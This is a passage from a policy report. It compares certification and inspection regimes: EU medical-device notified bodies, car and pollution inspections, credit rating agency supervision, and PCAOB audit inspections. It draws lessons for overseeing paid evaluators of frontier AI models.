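Stricter designation was one of several causes of the queue. The regulation also demanded more clinical evidence and required new certificates for nearly every device already on sale, so there would have been a backlog even with 80 notified bodies. Some manufacturers also applied late. But the first designation came only in January 2019, about twenty months after the regulation entered into force, and the shortage of designated bodies in the following years clearly made the backlog worse.

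The lesson for AI evaluators is mostly about timing. There are far fewer of them than there were notified bodies, and most are small. If a law required every frontier model to pass an approved evaluator's tests from a fixed date, and only two evaluators had approval by then, legislators would probably have to postpone the requirement or accept unapproved evaluators. It would be safer for the requirement to take effect a set period after, say, five evaluators have approval for the relevant tests.

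### Whether devices became safer

The new rules cover most of what went wrong at PIP, and outsiders now read notified bodies' files, so certifiers plausibly improved. But the drop from 80 bodies to 50 may reflect only that designation became harder or less profitable. Finding out whether it also reflects better certification would require comparing devices certified by the bodies that left with devices certified by those that stayed, and no such comparison is known.

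A 2016 *BMJ* study by Hwang and colleagues provides some evidence that the old system had a problem. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27% of devices that reached the EU market before the American one, compared with 14% of those that reached the American market first. But the American regulator reviews high-risk devices itself and usually asks for more clinical evidence, so the study does not isolate the effect of lax certifiers. It also ended before the new regulation, so it is not evidence on whether the reform helped.

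Counting incidents before and after the reform would not settle the question either. AFSSAPS received 11 times as many incident reports about PIP implants in the 21 months after suspending them as in the nine years before. Many of the later reports concerned ruptures from 2008 or 2009. Publicity had changed what surgeons reported, and stricter reporting rules could similarly make devices look more dangerous even as they got safer. Registers that follow every patient with a given implant would be much more informative, because they record how many implants did not fail.

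The loss of capacity is therefore well established, at least for the years around 2021, while the gain in safety is plausible but has not been measured. The reform may still have been justified, because a single fraud on the scale of PIP harms a great many people, and preventing one would not show up clearly in annual statistics.

### The proposal of December 2025

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. The proposal also appears to allow longer gaps between audits and to permit unannounced audits only when there is a specific reason. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text, and they could change any of this.

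Ending the fixed expiry date seems reasonable, since TÜV renewed PIP's approval three times without exposing the fraud. Restricting unannounced audits would be riskier because it would bring back something close to the Schmitt rule, under which a certifier only has to visit without warning after it notices a problem. From November 2004, TÜV's auditors had access to purchasing records that revealed the problem, but more than five years later they had still not made a surprise visit. If notified bodies need to save time, it would be better to keep random visits for the highest risk class and drop them for simpler devices.

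## Do certifiers who compete for clients become lenient? The field evidence

PIP chose TÜV, paid for its audits and could have switched to one of dozens of other notified bodies. We can't tell from one fraud whether certifiers in that position usually become lenient. Industries that produce thousands or millions of comparable assessments, such as car inspection and pollution auditing, provide better evidence. Most of it suggests that certifiers who compete for clients do become lenient, although the size of the effect varies enormously.

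### Why leniency can pay

A certifier has a reason to be lenient when the client chooses and pays it, wants a pass more than an accurate result, and can go elsewhere after a fail, and when outsiders can't tell a deserved pass from an undeserved one. If any of these conditions is missing, the reason is much weaker. For example, a driver who can't use another garage has little leverage over the one inspecting the car.

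Put as a rough formula, leniency pays if

(extra chance of losing the client after an honest fail) × (value of the client) > (chance of getting caught) × (cost of the sanction)

Suppose a harsh report would make Calder 30 percentage points more likely to drop Fenwick, which earns $6 million a year from Calder. Fenwick's expected loss in the first year alone would be $1.8 million. If an inspector had only a 17% chance of catching Fenwick, as calculated earlier, the sanction would have to cost more than $10.6 million to outweigh that loss, which is more than Fenwick's entire annual income of $10 million. The pressure can affect the judgement of Fenwick's staff even if none of them does this calculation.

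### Car inspections in New York, Chile and Sweden

Many American states leave emissions tests to licensed private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing their cars. Garages made most of their profit later, from repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

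For each garage, Bennett and colleagues counted the competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, adjusting for the area and for each car's mileage, age, make and model. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%. Since only 7% of cars fail, that rise is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in a hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

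Leniency explains the details better than the alternatives do, although garages do not choose their locations at random and a high pass rate does not prove cheating. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at those that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. They rose with competition only for cars built before 2001, for which cheating is easier. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, and the older cars may pass with two of these incomplete, while newer cars are allowed only one. Garages in their first year of testing responded most strongly to competitors.

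Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a far larger effect in Chile. The government there decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. It let an additional firm into 13 markets. Using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the study compared the same cars and firms before and after the change. Incumbents' overall pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rates on emissions tests alone rose by about 5 points from a base of 90%, which cut the failure rate by about half. The increase began at least two quarters before the new firm opened, presumably because incumbents wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it did.

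The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, which may explain why the New York figure is so small. Most garages there already had competitors nearby, so adding one more changed little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect, even though there were other signs of widespread cheating there.

They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% after a new firm entered. Part of that increase may have another cause, since the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing. The change in pass rates is less likely to have another cause, because the study followed individual cars.

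Sweden is a tougher test of the mechanism because its inspection stations may not sell repairs, so they have no repair business to protect. The rules were designed to prevent leniency, but Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish inspections from 2010 to 2015 and still found more of it in highly competitive markets.

### The Gujarat trial

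Pass rates are indirect evidence, because nobody tests the same car again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers did repeat auditors' measurements of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. These plants must submit a yearly pollution audit. Normally each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year.

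The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

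The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, which made it possible to compare false reporting in both groups:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Reported readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
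| Repeated readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Plants' average emissions about six months later, in standard deviations from the earlier average | 0.08 above | About 0.13 below |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeated readings exceeded it. Some auditors had probably measured nothing, since plants under that system paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the samples. An inspector could similarly check whether an AI evaluator's fee would cover the cost of the computing its report describes.

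Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low one. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a similar pattern in vehicle emissions tests, with the number of results dropping sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

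The reform reduced pollution as well as making reporting more honest. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants outside the reform, mainly because the worst polluters cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator keeps its most severe penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so plants with smaller violations had less reason to clean up. Similarly, accurate reports on AI models would probably change developers' behaviour only where someone was prepared to act on them.

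The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. Some parts might achieve little alone. A higher fee without checks would just add to auditors' profits, and repeated readings would be a weaker deterrent if plants could still hire the auditors best known for leniency.

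Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, although other things could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after readings at one of their plants were repeated. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so hiring better auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

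Nobody is known to have repeated the trial with another kind of assessor. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's old system was also so bad that almost any serious reform might have helped.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied both the auditors and who pays for the audits. They used records of 16,795 audits of working conditions that one company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour and locked emergency exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

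Audits found 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited that factory before, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand that bought its goods. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Longer service also increased the number of violations found, but with diminishing returns. All-female teams found about 5% more violations than all-male ones, and mixed teams 7% more. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

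Auditors found only about 0.2 more violations per audit on surprise visits than on announced ones, and that difference could be due to chance. Surprise visits are probably more useful against cheating that can be hidden quickly. Employees at PIP needed only a warning to hide the unapproved gel, whereas a factory given the same warning cannot easily add an emergency exit.

These results are less conclusive than Gujarat's because nobody independently recounted the violations. A returning auditor may report fewer violations because the factory has improved. Short and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. The company also assigned auditors largely by language and availability, not by how strict they were. The effect of familiarity therefore seems real but small. Rotating Fenwick's staff would help a little,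 but it wouldn't change the share of Fenwick's income that comes from Calder.

### Approved and still lenient

The regulator certified all of Gujarat's auditors, who had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification if caught filing false reports. Despite these rules, auditors falsely cleared 29% of readings. The regulator believed their reports were useless and barely looked at them.

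New York did more. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection stations, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 as a result of these audits and complaints from drivers. Bennett and colleagues' data include that year. The garages might have been worse without the audits, but the audits did not remove the effect of competition.

American cannabis laboratories are the closest parallel to accredited AI evaluators. They must be accredited, in many states to ISO standards, but Reuters' *Testing Turmoil* (2025) describes rules so inconsistent that they create a risk of inconsistent results. Licensed laboratories told Erickson, a reporter for the chemistry magazine *C&EN*, that they were losing customers to competitors willing to inflate potency figures and overlook mould and pesticides. In *Cannabis Science and Technology* (2025), the head of one laboratory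 said that clients in Massachusetts had threatened to leave unless it matched a rival's potency results. Laboratories that lose business have a motive to accuse their competitors, but these complaints are what one would expect when growers choose among laboratories and buyers pay more for a high potency figure on the label.

### Where certifiers stayed strict

The exceptions mostly involve clients who could not leave or did not want to. New York's fleet garages and Chile's monopolists both had captive customers, and passing bad cars would have put the monopolists' concession at risk without bringing them any business. In the factory study, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A brand that fears a scandal wants to know about locked exits, which may be why the effect of supplier payment was only 8%.

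Clients sometimes want accurate results for their own use. In Chile, safety inspections also became more lenient after a new firm entered, but accidents did not measurably increase, possibly because drivers learned about their bad brakes even when the car passed, and repaired them later. Drivers have much less reason to repair an exhaust that mainly harms other people.

The evidence that reputation prevents leniency is weaker. Duflo and colleagues mention some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they think reputation works better in markets with few auditors. But they add that without oversight, reporting has been unreliable even in some very concentrated markets, and inflated credit ratings before 2008 are an example. None of these studies isolates the effect of legal liability.

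### What carries over to AI evaluators

All the conditions for leniency can hold in AI evaluation. Developers choose their evaluators and can switch between them, and many pay them. Readers can rarely tell whether an evaluator tried hard to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. A single evaluator may also face more pressure than the certifiers in any of these studies, because a garage that loses one driver has hundreds of others, whereas Fenwick would lose most of its income if Calder left.

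Chile is weak evidence that AI needs a single evaluator for each kind of test, because Chilean drivers must have their cars inspected and only the government can admit another inspection firm. If Fenwick were the only evaluator able to test for biological risks, Calder could still skip the test, run its own or help a newcomer get started. A monopoly would protect Fenwick only if the law required the test and stopped Calder from choosing a substitute. A monopoly would also leave nobody to notice Fenwick's mistakes. Barahona and colleagues suggest an alternative that seems better suited to AI, which is to allow several firms but assign each client to one of them and charge clients who want to switch.

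Public reports give AI evaluation an advantage over car inspection. Researchers and rival evaluators can criticise Fenwick's methods, and a reputation for rigour may attract donors or government contracts. A theory about garages seeking repair work fits METR poorly, because METR is funded mainly by donations and has openly disagreed with Anthropic. It better fits commercial evaluators that also sell consulting. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which private monitors were more lax when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services.

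A developer may also want an accurate evaluation, especially if a dangerous capability could bring lawsuits. But it might still want a frank private report and a mild public one, and Fenwick can supply both. An inspector should therefore compare the two.

The largest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't cover evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Under Gujarat's reform, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and a plant that refused an audit risked closure. No such law requires AI developers to give an assigned evaluator access to their systems. If a central fund paid Fenwick, Calder could still punish a harsh report by offering two days of access next time instead of two weeks. Any scheme that copies Gujarat's central payment should therefore also set a minimum level of access in advance.

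### Repeating a sample of the tests

Repeating a sample of the measurements has the best support of the tools an inspector could use. The researchers used it to discover the scale of false reporting in Gujarat, and it was part of the only package here that a randomised trial has shown to reduce such reporting. It also works when every assessor is lenient. Barahona and colleagues point out that enforcement gets harder when all firms misreport, because none has an unusual pass rate. An inspector who compared Fenwick only with other evaluators would have the same problem, but a repeated test compares Fenwick's result with the model itself.

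This should be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while Calder can keep an exact copy of the model that Fenwick tested. After Fenwick submitted its results, some of its tests would be chosen at random, and a second team with the same access would repeat them. The team could come from a government institute or a university, as long as it did not sell evaluations to developers.

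Suppose Fenwick ran 500 automated tasks, with ten attempts at each, in an engagement that cost $900,000. With assumed prices for computing, staff and secure access, repeating the work would cost roughly this much:

| | 100 tasks | All 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, at $10 per attempt | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Two testers for two weeks, at $8,000 each per week | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Setting up secure access | $20,000 | $20,000 |
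| Total | $62,000 | $102,000 |
| Share of the original cost | 7% | 11% |

For long tasks, the computing could cost many times more. But even several times this total would be small next to the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant.

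The smaller sample would be enough to catch invented results or deleted runs. If both teams used the same 100 tasks, prompts and tools, chance would make their scores differ with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points would need explaining.

Repeating Fenwick's tests would not catch Fenwick using weak prompts to please Calder, because the second team would use the same prompts. The second team should therefore also test the model in its own way and add some tests that Fenwick left out. In Gujarat, the regulator fixed the list of pollutants, so auditors could not omit one that would embarrass their client.

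Human uplift studies are harder to check by repetition. Repeating one with a fifth of the participants would reveal very little, and a full repeat could double the cost. It would be cheaper to have other experts re-mark a sample of the participants' answers. A review of a developer's risk report, or weeks of work inside its offices, depends so much on judgement that a second team could reach a different conclusion in good faith.

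Differences between the two teams' prompts also make individual comparisons noisy. If each team's choices shift the score by a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier example, two honest teams will often differ by 8 points, but over ten engagements chance would move the average gap by only about 2.7 points. If Fenwick's scores were 6 points too low on average, the accreditation body would have good reason to investigate. It should check whether the gap was as large for Fenwick's other clients, because Fenwick might just be worse at prompting. With only ten engagements a year, the accreditation body would probably need a few years of results to tell.

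## Supervision of credit rating agencies after 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Only years of repayments and defaults show whether an agency's ratings were any good, whereas a second team can repeat a pollution reading within weeks. The borrower usually picks the agency and pays for the rating, as Calder does with Fenwick. After the 2008 financial crisis, American and European regulators began to inspect the agencies closely but left this arrangement in place. Their experience is therefore a fairly direct test of what inspection can achieve while the client still pays.

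### Why official recognition did not help

Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold bonds that paid out as the homeowners repaid. The safest bonds in each bundle were paid first, so they lost money only after the other bonds were wiped out. A rating agency had to confirm that the other bonds could absorb enough losses for the safest ones to earn a triple-A rating, the highest grade. The fewer of these other bonds the agency required, the more triple-A bonds the bank could sell from the same loans. The bank could show the deal to several agencies and hire the most generous, a practice called rating shopping. A few banks arranged most of the deals, so a strict agency risked losing years of business.

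The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Leniency was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how many homeowners would default together if house prices fell nationwide, so even an honest analyst using them would have rated the securities too highly.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recognised rating agencies since 1975, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. But its staff mainly checked whether the market already accepted an agency, and had no regular programme for examining it afterwards. Congress replaced this process with formal registration in 2006. The SEC registered the first agencies in 2007, when many of the bad bonds were already on the market.

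### The two regimes

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC. Its staff must examine every registered agency at least once a year and publish a summary of what they find. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, from S&P and Moody's to specialists such as Demotech, which rates insurers.

In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has registered and supervised agencies directly since July 2011. An agency therefore cannot choose a lenient national authority, as a notified body might. ESMA can demand records, interview staff, inspect offices and withdraw registration. ESMA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 20 registered agencies.

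Congress forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and EU law contains a similar ban, so neither supervisor may decide whether a rating is right. SEC (2025) therefore warns that registration is not a "seal of approval". American insurance regulators nonetheless accepted ratings from any registered agency when deciding how much capital an insurer must hold. They have since acknowledged that this may amount to "blind reliance", and in 2024 they adopted a process for challenging individual ratings.

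### What the examiners check

SEC staff pick a sample of ratings, weighted towards the riskier ones, and compare each file with the rating agency's published method. The January 2025 report on the 2024 examinations (a newer one followed in April 2026) describes a medium-sized agency that left out part of its own methodology when rating one entity. The error lasted about five years. Several rating committees missed it, and SEC staff apparently missed it too in their yearly examinations. A committee chair noticed it in 2023, and the agency reported itself.

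Examiners also check compliance with the rule that nobody who helps determine a rating may sell the agency's services or be influenced by sales considerations. At one small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that many ratings needed to change, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings but issued a warning letter. GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* reports that, in an earlier examination, staff found an agency that had delayed downgrades to give issuers time to restructure their deals. An inspector of AI evaluators would most want to detect this kind of favour.

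If an analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate, the agency must carry out a "look-back" review of whether the conflict influenced the rating. If it did, the agency must promptly disclose the conflict and publish either a corrected rating or a confirmation of the old one. Agencies must also report certain moves to the SEC, which publishes the reports. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers before they left, but not those of other companies.

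A rating agency must keep its messages about ratings. For bonds backed by pools of loans, it must also record why a rating differs materially from the result of a model it relied on heavily. Without that record, an examiner can't tell whether the agency departed from the model out of sound judgement or as a favour. The 2024 examinations found that two agencies had failed to record such a reason.

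The report lists 25 findings across eight agencies and none for the other two. About five concern conflicts of interest, and the rest concern methods, records, disclosure, complaints or confidential information. The staff classed only three findings as serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings, or to suggest possible fraud. Two of the three involved conflicts of interest, including a case in which an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities they owned. The agencies themselves reported two of the three, which suggests that examination works partly by giving firms a reason to report their own problems.

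ESMA's findings for 2025 are similar but much less detailed. It told certain agencies to improve how they protect the independence and quality of ratings. It also ordered remedies for inconsistent use of methods, too few analysts and weak internal controls.

The American findings have probably become milder over time. Carrier Management (2013) reported that six agencies had not followed their own methods and four had failed to separate analysts from the business side. But these counts depend on which files SEC staff sample and what they choose to report. Some agencies also resist the staff's recommendations. In 2022 the staff told a small agency, which the public report does not name, not to issue ratings until it understood all the material facts. Two years later it had still not fixed the problem.

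### The sanctions

The main American cases are these:

| Year | Agency | Reason | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Egan-Jones | False statements in its application for registration | 18-month ban from rating asset-backed and government securities |
| 2015 | S&P | Published one method and used a looser one | Over $58 million and a one-year ban from part of its market |
| 2018 | Moody's | Weak controls over models, inconsistent rating symbols | $16.25 million |
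| 2020 | Morningstar | Analysts took part in sales | $3.5 million |
| 2022 | Egan-Jones | Conflicts, including too much revenue from one client | About $2 million, including a penalty for its founder |
| 2022 | S&P | Sales staff pressed analysts over a mortgage deal | $20 million |
| 2024 | Six agencies | Failure to keep messages about ratings | About $49 million |

The SEC's ban on Egan-Jones was the first time it had barred any rating agency, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. S&P was barred from rating bonds backed by pools of commercial mortgages from many borrowers. In 2011 S&P had told investors it calculated borrowers' ability to pay one way, while using a more generous calculation for several deals. It also paid $19 million to two states. Penalties from routine supervision are far smaller than the separate settlements over pre-crisis ratings.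 S&P settled claims by the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled similar claims for $864 million in 2017.

ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* gives reasons and amounts for its cases up to early 2026, and ESMA (2026) adds the latest. This table leaves out five Nordic banks that issued ratings without being registered:

| Year | Agency | Reason | Fine |
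|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | S&P | Wrongly suggested a downgrade of France | None |
| 2015 | DBRS | Weak policies, compliance and records | €30,000 |
| 2016 | Fitch | Too little notice to Slovenia of a downgrade, leaks of ratings | €1,380,000 |
| 2017 | Moody's | Poor presentation of ratings and disclosure of methods | €1,240,000 |
| 2019 | Fitch | Conflicts through a shareholder | €5,132,500 |
| 2020 | Scope | Did not apply its method systematically | €640,000 |
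| 2021 | Moody's | Conflicts through shareholders | €3,703,000 |
| 2023 | S&P | Published ratings before the securities were issued | €1,110,000 |
| 2024 | Scope | Conflicts, weak controls, side services | €2,197,500 |
| 2025 | Modefinance | Implied that ESMA endorsed its ratings | €420,000 |
| 2026 | Moody's | Misreported data to ESMA | €2,145,000 |

Six of these 18 cases, three American and three European, mainly concern conflicts of interest. The other 12 concern methods, records, disclosure, controls or dealings with the supervisor. Conflicts of interest account for 61% of the European fines but only about a sixth of the American ones.

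The size of a fine does not reliably reflect the harm done. ESMA must follow a formula set by law and has "no discretion", according to its official Zelenko (2025). Scope paid a fine for not applying its method properly. Moody's later paid more than three times as much for sending ESMA faulty data, although this did not affect the ratings on Moody's own website.

The 2019 Fitch case is the closest parallel to an evaluator whose owner has a conflict of interest. Agence Europe's *ESMA imposes a fine of more than €5 million* reports that one person indirectly owned 20% of three Fitch companies between June 2013 and April 2018, while sitting on the boards of three entities that Fitch rated. EU rules bar an agency from issuing new ratings of a company if someone who owns at least 10% of the agency sits on the company's board, so ESMA did not have to prove that any rating was too high. But the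 breach lasted almost five years, even though ESMA had full access to the agency and the shareholding and board seats were easy to check.

### Did ratings get better?

There is good historical evidence that who pays for a credit rating affects the rating. S&P charged investors until 1974, when it began to charge issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from being generous.

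The evidence on competition is more contested. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival of S&P and Moody's in corporate bonds. In industries where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. This fits the evidence from car inspections in Chile. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no inflation after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings were high for other reasons.

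*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), the best-known study of the reforms' effect, found that corporate ratings became lower after the act but not more accurate. The agencies gave more poor ratings to companies that did not default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The effect was stronger where Fitch was weak and S&P and Moody's had more reputation to protect, so the agencies seem to have lowered ratings to protect themselves.

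This is discouraging, but it is not really a test of yearly examination, because the data end in 2012, soon after the first examinations, and the SEC adopted many of the detailed rules only in 2014. The act also made it easier to sue agencies, which could by itself explain the agencies' pessimism. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found more favourable results. Corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, though investors seemed to rely on them less. No known study separates the effect of the examinations from everything else that changed.

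When S&P's inconsistent calculations came to light in July 2011, issuers largely stopped hiring it for the affected type of mortgage bond. *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) found that S&P then eased its standards compared with other agencies and won back some of the business. The SEC was examining S&P every year during this period.

### Private ratings

Agencies increasingly issue private ratings, which only the client and selected investors see. These ratings are the newest part of the market and the least reassuring. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or roughly one every two working days.

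Investors often pay for private ratings themselves, but a conflict of interest remains. An insurer that buys a highly rated loan can hold less capital against it, so it wants a high rating as much as the borrower does. SEC staff think competitive pressure is worse for private ratings because outsiders cannot criticise ratings they never see. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research that found the ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA (2026), an agency that issues many private ratings, replies that they are about as stable as its public ones, but a stable rating can still be too high.

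An AI evaluation that only the developer and a few customers read would have the same weakness. Having customers pay for it would not help much if they needed a passing result to satisfy their own regulators or insurers.

### Can examination work while the issuer pays?

Supporters of yearly examination can point to its findings, which include sales staff pressuring analysts, favours to issuers and undisclosed departures from rating methods. Agencies now dismiss analysts, rerun committees and report their own errors, and few would have done so without a supervisor. An agency also has more to lose from a ban from part of the market than from a fine. The alternatives have flaws too. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to issuers. The SEC reported to Congress in December 2012, but issuers still choose their own agencies.

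The sceptics' best argument is that an agency that wants more business can lower the standards in its published method and then apply that method faithfully to every client. The SEC had a case against S&P because S&P's calculation differed from the one it had published. If S&P had published the looser calculation, examiners would have had nothing to object to, because they are not allowed to judge methods.

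The sceptics seem right about ratings. Examination can hold an agency to its own standards, but the client's money still influences how strict those standards are. AI evaluation could partly avoid this problem if legislators let the authority judge the tests themselves. Its inspectors could then object to weak prompts, whereas the SEC's examiners have to ignore similar leniency in an agency's standards. The authority would still have to avoid imposing one official method on a young science.

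### What an AI regime could copy

Examining every AI evaluator each year is affordable. The SEC examines ten credit rating agencies annually, and there are probably about as many serious frontier AI evaluators. Yearly examinations would be much better than the two-year gap ISO/IEC 17011 allows. The Fitch case suggests that ownership and board seats need checking more often, and a clerk could do this every month.

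Publishing inspection findings is also worth copying, but the findings should name the firms. The SEC's staff list findings in random order under labels such as "Small NRSRO #2", so clients cannot tell which agencies to avoid. ESMA names every firm it sanctions and, since 2018, has published detailed decisions. An AI authority could publish each evaluator's serious findings by name, along with the evaluator's reply. Being named would make some evaluators more defensive with inspectors, so the authority might withhold the names of those that reported and fixed a problem themselves.

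Reviewing the past work of departing staff would suit AI evaluators especially well, because people move so often between evaluators and developers. In the American version, the agency reviews its own ratings, which is an obvious flaw. An AI authority could have someone else repeat the tests. Suppose two of Fenwick's staff join Calder after working on three evaluations of Calder's models in the previous year. At the prices assumed earlier, repeating 100 tasks from each evaluation would cost about $186,000, or 2% of Fenwick's income. The review should also cover job talks that don't lead to a job, since someone hoping for an offer has the same motive whether or not they get one.

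The SEC's limit on revenue from one client would be harder to adopt. An agency may not rate a client that requests the rating and supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last financial year. When Egan-Jones expected a large insurer to exceed the limit, it asked for an exemption. The SEC refused in March, partly because private ratings are hard for outsiders to scrutinise (SEC, 2026). The order does not accuse Egan-Jones of inflating any rating. The commission also doubted that month whether the firm had the resources "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026).

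Under the 10% rule, Fenwick could not have tested Calder's models even when Calder supplied only 15% of its income. But an evaluator needs at least 11 paying clients to keep each of them below 10%, and there are not that many frontier developers. The SEC faced a milder version of this problem with Kroll, a newer agency in a market with few issuers, and gave it temporary exemptions from 2011 while it diversified its clients. An AI authority could start with a higher limit, perhaps 30%, count free computing as income, and lower the limit as the market grows. This would barely affect evaluators funded by donations or public money. Fenwick would have had to find other clients or turn down some of Calder's work well before Calder's share reached 60%.

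## Inspection of completed audits by the US audit regulator

SEC staff who examine a credit rating agency are not allowed to judge its methods. By contrast, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, read the file of a finished audit and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB's record is probably the best evidence on whether reviewing finished work can offset that conflict of interest.

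Congress created the board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another, much as accreditation bodies still do.

### How the board inspects an audit firm

A firm that audits public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and accept inspection, as Law360's *An Overview Of Recent Trends In PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2013) explains. Under PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 such companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. In 2024 the board inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 public company audits, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

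The PCAOB selects most of the audits it inspects because they look risky and some at random, and the audit firm cannot influence the choice. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics, such as work sent to offshore service centres, chose the other four. All three audits with serious deficiencies were among the 48 chosen by risk. Over three years of Deloitte inspections, 15% of the audits chosen by risk had serious deficiencies (21 of 138), against 7% of the others (3 of 45). With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. An authority for AI evaluators should publish results for the random picks separately, because only those indicate how good an evaluator's work is overall.

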